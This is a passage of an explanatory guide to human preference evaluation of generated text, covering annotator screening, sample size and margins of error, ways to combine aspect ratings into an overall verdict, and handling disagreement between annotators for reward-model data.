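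- Numbers shown one after another in a short video, which people then type. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check and only 17% of AI agents did.
- Written answers. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine AI agents and found no single check that reliably caught them all, but written answers separated agents from people best.

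Most of this evidence comes from surveys with written answers, but annotators choosing between A and B write nothing to examine. A researcher could ask for a one-sentence reason on a random tenth of the pairs and record whether annotators copy the texts. Distractors are of little use because a language model can easily spot an answer to the wrong prompt. Questions about accuracy make copying and tab switching harder to interpret, because honest annotators do both to look things up. Prolific warns that its own detection tool gives false alarms on such tasks.

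*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a first study, then limiting the main study to people who gave good data in the first. A text study can use its screening test as the first study, so that one test checks for carelessness, lack of skill and AI use.

### How many pairs to compare

Good annotators can't make up for a sample that is too small. If system A wins a share *p* of *n* independent pairs, with ties left out, the usual margin of error is

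margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 pairs and a 60% win rate, this is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096, or almost ten percentage points.

| Independent pairs | 95% interval around a 60% win rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,600 | 58% to 62% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If people really prefer A 60% of the time, a study with 100 pairs has about an even chance of showing a significant preference. With 200 pairs the chance is about 80%, and with 400 it is about 98%. Many studies are smaller than this. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries. Most of these papers covered fewer than 50 summaries, and only 12 included any statistical analysis.

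Having five people judge each of 100 pairs produces 500 answers, but they are not worth as much as answers about 500 different pairs. If the 100 prompts happen to suit system A, the fifth annotator sees the same lucky prompts as the first four. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent answers, where *m* is the number of annotators per pair and *r* is the correlation between two annotators' answers about the same pair:

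equivalent answers = (pairs × *m*) / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.4, the 500 answers are worth 500 / 2.6 = 192 independent ones. The margin around a 60% win rate is then about 7 points, compared with 4 if all 500 were treated as independent. Even with unlimited annotators, the 100 pairs could be worth at most 100 / 0.4 = 250 independent answers.

Several answers per pair are still useful for measuring agreement and correcting individual mistakes. Thomson and Reiter recommend three annotators per text for finding errors, since using five made little difference. To compare two systems, a researcher could have three people judge 100 of the pairs and one person judge each of the rest. Those single answers should come from many people, because otherwise they would all reflect one annotator's taste.

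### A small expert panel or a larger crowd

The illustrative calculation below assumes a budget of $1,200, a different pair for every answer, and a true preference for A in 60% of pairs. The freelancers cost $10 per applicant and $1.10 per pair including the bonus, the rates in *RANKGEN*, and five of ten applicants pass. Crowd workers cost 37 cents per pair, the rate Gienapp and colleagues paid, and selecting them costs $514, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. The accuracies of 90% and 62% come from *LONGEVAL*, while the 80% is a guess.

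| Annotators | Answers the budget buys | Assumed accuracy | Expected result for A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 screened freelancers | 1,000 | 90% | 58% | 55% to 61% |
| 12 screened crowd workers | 1,854 | 80% | 56% | 54% to 58% |
| Unscreened crowd workers | 3,243 | 62% | 52% | 51% to 54% |

Random mistakes pull the result towards 50%. Freelancers who are right 90% of the time will choose A in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of pairs. The unscreened crowd gives more than three times as many answers, but its errors hide most of A's lead.

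The comparison depends heavily on the question. Crowd workers should be much more than 62% accurate when judging the fluency of short texts, which is easier than checking clauses against a long story. In this example, the unscreened crowd becomes the better buy once its accuracy exceeds about 73%, if the researcher has thousands of different pairs to show. With only 400 pairs, most of the crowd's extra answers would be repeat judgements of the same pairs, which favours the freelancers.

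The screened crowd looks competitive only because people earned so little for taking the first test. At $15 an hour, testing 200 people would cost more than the whole budget. It would be cheaper to start with a five-minute test that removes people who make no effort, and give the longer test only to those who remain.

This arithmetic doesn't apply when overall preference is a matter of taste, because no answer is then more accurate than another. In that case, the money is better spent on collecting a few answers from each of several hundred intended readers.

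## Combining the answers and handling conflicts between them

The annotator in the bread example found output A more fluent, found output B more relevant, and called a tie on similarity. To combine these answers, a researcher can code each one as +1 if it favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 for a tie, then give each aspect a weight and add up the results:

score = (fluency weight × 1) + (relevance weight × −1) + (similarity weight × 0)

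A wins if the score is positive, and B wins if it is negative.

| Fluency weight | Relevance weight | Similarity weight | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.2 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | B |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Neither |

The tie on similarity has no effect, so A wins whenever fluency has more weight than relevance. All three sets of weights are reasonable, so the aspect answers alone don't determine a winner. Only the annotator's answer to the overall preference question shows that they preferred B.

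### Choosing the weights in advance

Equal weights are not neutral, because a plain average assumes that every aspect is equally important, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. The result also depends on how the researcher divides up the questions. If a form has one question each on grammar, naturalness and relevance, the first two both measure fluency, so fluency makes up two-thirds of the total.

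A weighted sum also lets a response's strengths make up for its faults. That is fine for a birthday message, where a good joke can excuse a clumsy sentence, but not for medical advice, where fluency can't make up for a dangerous dose. For tasks like medical advice, the researcher can first set a minimum standard, such as having no dangerous errors, and apply the weights only to responses that meet it.

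### Fitting the weights to overall judgements

Researchers who have overall answers as well as aspect answers can estimate the weights by regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall answers. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, did this with 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had two answers by Reddit users and two by ChatGPT, from May 2023. Three crowd workers rated every answer on four scales:

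- factuality, from 0 to 3
- amount of information, from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much)
- formality, from −1 (too casual) to 1 (too formal)
- overall acceptability, from 0 to 3

The ideal score for information and formality is 0, in the middle of the scale, so the researchers converted every aspect rating into a distance from the ideal. A distance of 0 is perfect and a distance of 1 is as bad as the scale allows. The fitted formula was:

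acceptability = 3 − 2.05 × (factuality distance) − 0.74 × (information distance) − 0.34 × (formality distance)

This version of the formula follows the paper's description of the scales, because the paper's printed equation seems to swap factuality and formality. One Reddit answer, about why people dislike recordings of their own voice, averaged 1.7 for factuality, −1.0 for information and −0.7 for formality. Its distances are therefore 0.43, 1.0 and 0.7, and the formula predicts an acceptability of 3 − 0.89 − 0.74 − 0.24 = 1.1, compared with the workers' average of 1.0.

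Kamoda and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the data. On the other 20%, predicted and actual acceptability correlated at 0.853, so the three aspects account for about 73% of the variation. Part of this strong correlation probably comes from the gap between ChatGPT's answers, which averaged about 2.4 for acceptability and 2.5 for factuality, and the Reddit users' answers, which averaged about 1.3 and 1.8. Almost any rating that separates ChatGPT from Reddit users would predict acceptability fairly well. A developer comparing two current models wouldn't have such a large gap, and should fit new weights instead of using these.

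### When a simple sum works as well

Fitted weights aren't always better than equal ones. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied speech rather than text in *SpeechCritic*. For each pair of Japanese recordings, three native Japanese speakers compared the two with an English original and judged them overall and on five aspects: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults.

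For each aspect, the researchers subtracted the votes for B from the votes for A and divided the difference by the number of listeners. They added the five results with equal weights. This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A more flexible model, which weighted each aspect separately and used the rate of ties, predicted it in 92.1%. For Spanish recordings, where listeners agreed less, the simple sum was correct in 82.6% of comparisons.

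Ties partly explain why the weights mattered so little. Listeners answered "tie" to about 55% of the aspect questions, so a typical pair had a winner on only about two of the five aspects. The choice of positive weights can change the overall winner only when those aspects favour different recordings.

The 93% agreement is probably also partly due to the order of the questions. Listeners chose the overall winner first and judged the aspects afterwards, so they may have picked aspect answers that justified their choice. The sum agreed with the majority more often than a single listener typically did (about 86%, on a different set of comparisons). This is easier to explain if the three listeners based both their aspect answers and their overall choices on the same general impressions. Huo and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that listeners form an overall preference by adding up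 the five aspects.

### Why a fitted weight is not a cause

Kamoda and colleagues' regression shows which ratings go together, which can happen for several reasons. Its weights therefore don't establish that improving factuality will raise acceptability about six times as much as improving formality.

A regression can give weight to an aspect only because it correlates with another that annotators weren't asked about. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, but the researcher asks only about relevance, and the two correlate at 0.6. With all ratings standardized, a regression of overall preference on relevance gives relevance a weight of 0.6, even though making texts more relevant without making them more accurate would not change anyone's preference.

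Overall preference can also influence the ratings of individual qualities, if a halo effect makes annotators rate a text they like as more factual. A quality's weight also depends on the texts in the study. If a quality hardly varies between texts, it can't predict much, however much annotators care about it, as with the rare fluency errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

To find out what causes a preference, researchers have to change one quality and keep the others the same. They could take 200 texts, add grammatical mistakes to a random half, and measure how much less often people prefer those texts. Fitted weights are still useful for predicting overall preferences about similar texts and for deciding which qualities to test in experiments.

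### Declaring a winner only when no aspects conflict

Another method avoids choosing weights altogether. It declares a winner only if one text is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. With each answer coded as before and written as *x*, the rule is:

- A wins if every *x* ≥ 0 and at least one *x* > 0
- B wins if every *x* ≤ 0 and at least one *x* < 0
- otherwise there is no winner

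This is known as Pareto dominance. It leaves the bread example undecided, because A wins on fluency and B on relevance.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested the rule on MultiPref, which has three aspects and four annotators per pair. Using each annotator's own aspect answers, the rule produced a winner in 69.5% of 4,847 judgements by 80 annotators. The researchers then replaced those answers with other people's answers about the same pair and counted how often the rule's winner was the opposite of the annotator's overall choice.

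| Source of the aspect answers | Contradictions in the main test | Contradictions in a follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 16 of 2,707 (0.6%) | 12 of 2,175 (0.6%) |
| One other annotator | – | 651 of 2,175 (29.9%) |
| The average of the other three | 780 of 2,707 (28.8%) | 590 of 2,175 (27.1%) |

Other people's aspect answers predict an annotator's preference better than chance (50%), but far less well than the annotator's own answers do. Averaging did not cause this gap, since a single colleague's answers did no better than the average of three in the follow-up test.

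### Why annotators rarely contradict themselves

The low figure of 0.6% is partly expected, because it would be strange for someone to prefer a response they think is less helpful, less truthful and more harmful. The gap between 0.6% and 28.8% is harder to explain, and there are at least three possibilities.

Annotators may have personal standards that affect all their answers. One person may consider a refusal helpful because the request was risky, while another considers it useless. Each person's aspect answers match their own overall preference but don't predict the other's. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, and so would a wish to be consistent, since people who have just favoured A on three aspects may feel silly choosing B overall.

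Personal standards must explain some of the gap, because people differ about length, tone and refusals, but they probably don't explain all of it. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their answers on repeated comparisons. If annotators formed each answer independently, that much inconsistency should produce a contradiction rate above 0.6%, even though pairs with no conflict are easier to judge. Giving the answers in one sitting probably makes them more consistent with each other.

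A researcher could separate these explanations by asking for the overall preference again a week later, without the aspect questions. If annotators have lasting personal standards, their old aspect answers should predict the new choice about as well as their old overall choice does. If they mainly wanted to be consistent, the old aspect answers should predict it less well. To look for a halo effect, the researcher could include pairs that contain the same facts in different styles. Annotators who call their favourite more truthful in those pairs are letting their general impression affect the answer.

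Aspect answers from separate groups of annotators can show which system wins more often on each aspect, but they are a poor guide to what any one person would prefer.

### What people choose when aspects conflict

Conflict pairs are more informative because people have to make a trade-off. The same researchers analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, which had four aspects. The table shows how often participants preferred the model that won on fewer aspects. It leaves out overall ties, and the last row is calculated from the paper's counts.

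| Aspect answers | Comparisons with an overall winner | Overall choice went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 22,437 | 196 (0.9%) |
| Three aspects against one | 723 | 28 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, with one tie | 2,002 | 263 (13.1%) |

Participants sided with the majority of aspects in most conflicts, but less often as the majority narrowed. In another 3,715 comparisons, the aspects were either all tied or evenly split, so counting them can't produce a winner.

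Some participants may have treated safety as more important than the other aspects. By calculation from the same counts, participants sided with trust, ethics and safety in 14 of the 225 cases (6.2%) where it disagreed with the other three aspects. When one of the other aspects stood alone, they sided with it in 14 of 498 cases (2.8%). Fourteen cases in each group are too few to be confident of this difference.

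The researchers also tried to learn each MultiPref annotator's personal weights from up to four of that person's earlier choices in conflict pairs. For two of the 80 annotators, no set of weights fit even those few choices. For the rest, the learned weights settled some later conflicts that the dominance rule had left open, but contradicted the annotator's overall preference in 16 of 106 cases (15%). This is much better than guessing, but not accurate enough to replace asking annotators for their overall preference.

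Using a language model to combine the answers doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflict pairs twice each, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. When the instructions forbade choosing a winner, it never chose one. When they left the trade-off open, it chose a winner in 176 of 400 judgements, 119 of them without stating any assumption about which aspect mattered more. If a researcher already has the aspect answers, applying a written formula is safer, because anyone can check it.

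### When annotators disagree with each other

Conflicts between annotators raise a similar problem. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators favoured different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or tied. As in MultiPref, taste seems to explain most disagreements in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these, length played a part in 44% and formatting in 32%, while errors played a part in 24%.

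The order in which a researcher combines the answers can change which text wins. Suppose three annotators each judge a pair of texts on three aspects and prefer the text that wins on more of them.

| | Fluency | Relevance | Similarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | A | A |
| Annotator 2 | A | B | B | B |
| Annotator 3 | B | A | B | B |
| Majority | A | A | B | B |

If the researcher takes the majority on each aspect first, A wins on two of the three aspects. But two of the three annotators prefer B. For a study of what people prefer, it therefore makes more sense to combine each person's answers before counting people, or to use their overall preferences.

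### Majority labels or the full spread of answers

Most projects reduce several overall answers to one label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected three to five preferences per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, +1, +1 and +1, where negative numbers favour response A, positive numbers favour response B, and numbers further from zero mean stronger preferences. This method keeps the three +1 answers and discards the two strongest preferences, so the label is a slight preference for B. If only three people answer, with −1, +1 and +1, the average is 0.33 and the label becomes a tie.

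Discarding outliers makes sense if they are mistakes, but if they reflect differences in taste, the label hides that many readers would dislike the winner. Such labels also don't show a reward model which preferences were nearly unanimous. *Diverging Preferences* tested in 2024 whether reward models could identify the pairs that had strongly divided annotators, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

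| Reward model, trained on MultiPref | Finding divisive pairs | Predicting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% |
| One score per response, every annotator's label | 0.438 | 64.8% |
| An average and a spread for each response | 0.615 | 66.4% |

Training on every annotator's answer helped only when the model could represent disagreement by giving a spread of scores instead of a single score. This model was only moderately good at finding pairs that divided annotators, but it was no worse at predicting preferences.

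*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* takes a different approach, with several reward models instead of one. The aim is for the share of models that prefer a response to match the share of people who do:

calibration error = average of (share of models preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)²

If 70% of annotators prefer A, a single reward model that picks A has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on that pair. Ten reward models, seven of which pick A, together have an error of zero. The developer could then train a separate language model with each reward model and let users choose one.

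The spread of answers is less reliable when fewer people judge each pair. If a population is evenly divided, four annotators will split two against two only 37.5% of the time. Half the time they will split three against one, which looks like a clear majority. These chance differences average out over thousands of pairs, but a single split is weak evidence of how divided the population is.

Neither taking a majority vote nor keeping the spread of answers suits questions of fact. The majority can outvote a careful annotator who spots an error, and reporting how many people missed it is not much better. For questions of taste, keeping the spread is better because the disagreement is part of the result. A majority label is enough when the study has to produce a single decision, provided the researcher also reports how close the votes were.

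### Averaging ratings

Averages can mislead even when a single annotator gives all the ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that rounding to a whole number can reverse a true preference, for example when an annotator privately values each text on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but rounds up when giving a rating.

| System | Private values | True average | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
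| X | 2.9 and 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

The annotator gets more from X, but Y has the higher average rating. This can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when researchers compare similar systems.

Averaging across annotators adds another problem, because some use more of the scale than others. If two annotators rate A one point above B and a third rates B three points above A, B has the higher average although most annotators prefer A. That may be fair if the third annotator has a stronger preference, but not if they just tend to give extreme scores.

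As an alternative, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowd workers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, and estimate the chance that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected readers to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one in all three comparisons, prefer people to the smallest model, and be indifferent between people and the largest. The estimates matched all five expectations, while five-point ratings matched only two.

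The ratings did better than that suggests. In the remaining size comparisons, the larger models also had higher average ratings, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The largest model was also rated above the human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this is probably an error, because crowd workers in a study by Clark, August and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart. But that study didn't ask which texts people liked, and readers may have liked the model's stories more.

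Their advice about aspects is more persuasive. They recommend asking annotators directly which text they prefer, in addition to the narrower questions, because aspects affect one another and nobody knows in advance how much each should count.

### Testing several aspects at once

Each extra question also gives chance another opportunity to produce a false finding. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a researcher tests for a difference in fluency, relevance, similarity and overall preference. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

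1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Answers about the same text are usually correlated, which lowers the figure. If the answers to all four questions were always identical, the figure would be 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0125. The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm. Holm is the better default because it gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences.

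It also helps to name one main question before collecting data. If that question is about overall preference, the researcher can test it at the full 5% level and treat the aspects as possible explanations. This seems to be rare. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of papers on text generation stated their hypotheses and 23% reported any test of statistical significance.

The test also has to allow for repeated answers from the same people. Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2023), in *How to do human evaluation*, suggest mixed-effects models for such data. For a comparison without ties, the model could be

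log odds of choosing A = A's general advantage + the annotator's leaning + the prompt's leaning

An annotator who likes short answers, or a prompt that happens to suit A, then has less influence on the estimate of A's general advantage.

### What to report

Researchers should report enough for a reader to redo the combination with different weights. This means the wins, ties and losses for every question, and preferably each annotator's answers with names removed. If they use a combined score, they should also report how they coded the answers, what weights they used, whether they chose both before seeing the results, and whether other reasonable weights would change the winner.

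Pairs where the aspect answers conflict are worth counting separately. Suppose that in a study of 400 pairs, A is more fluent but B is more relevant in 70. If annotators prefer B overall in 45 of these, prefer A in 20 and call a tie in 5, then they chose the more relevant text in 69% of the conflicts that weren't ties, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This percentage is easier to understand than a fitted weight, and it doesn't require assuming that people add up aspects. It doesn't prove that relevance caused the preference, since the more relevant texts may also have been more accurate.

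The overall answer should stay separate from the aspect scores whenever the study is about what people prefer. Adding it to them would count the same qualities twice, and replacing it with a score calculated from them would leave out qualities the form didn't ask about, such as humour or warmth. It should also stay separate in data for training a reward model, because developers can calculate a weighted score from the aspects later but can't recover an overall preference that nobody recorded.

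A combined score makes more sense when an organization, rather than the annotator, is entitled to set the priorities. A hospital choosing a system to write patient leaflets can decide that accuracy counts for more than style, even if patients prefer the livelier text. It should still look at the patients' overall preferences, because even an accurate leaflet won't help patients who don't want to read it.
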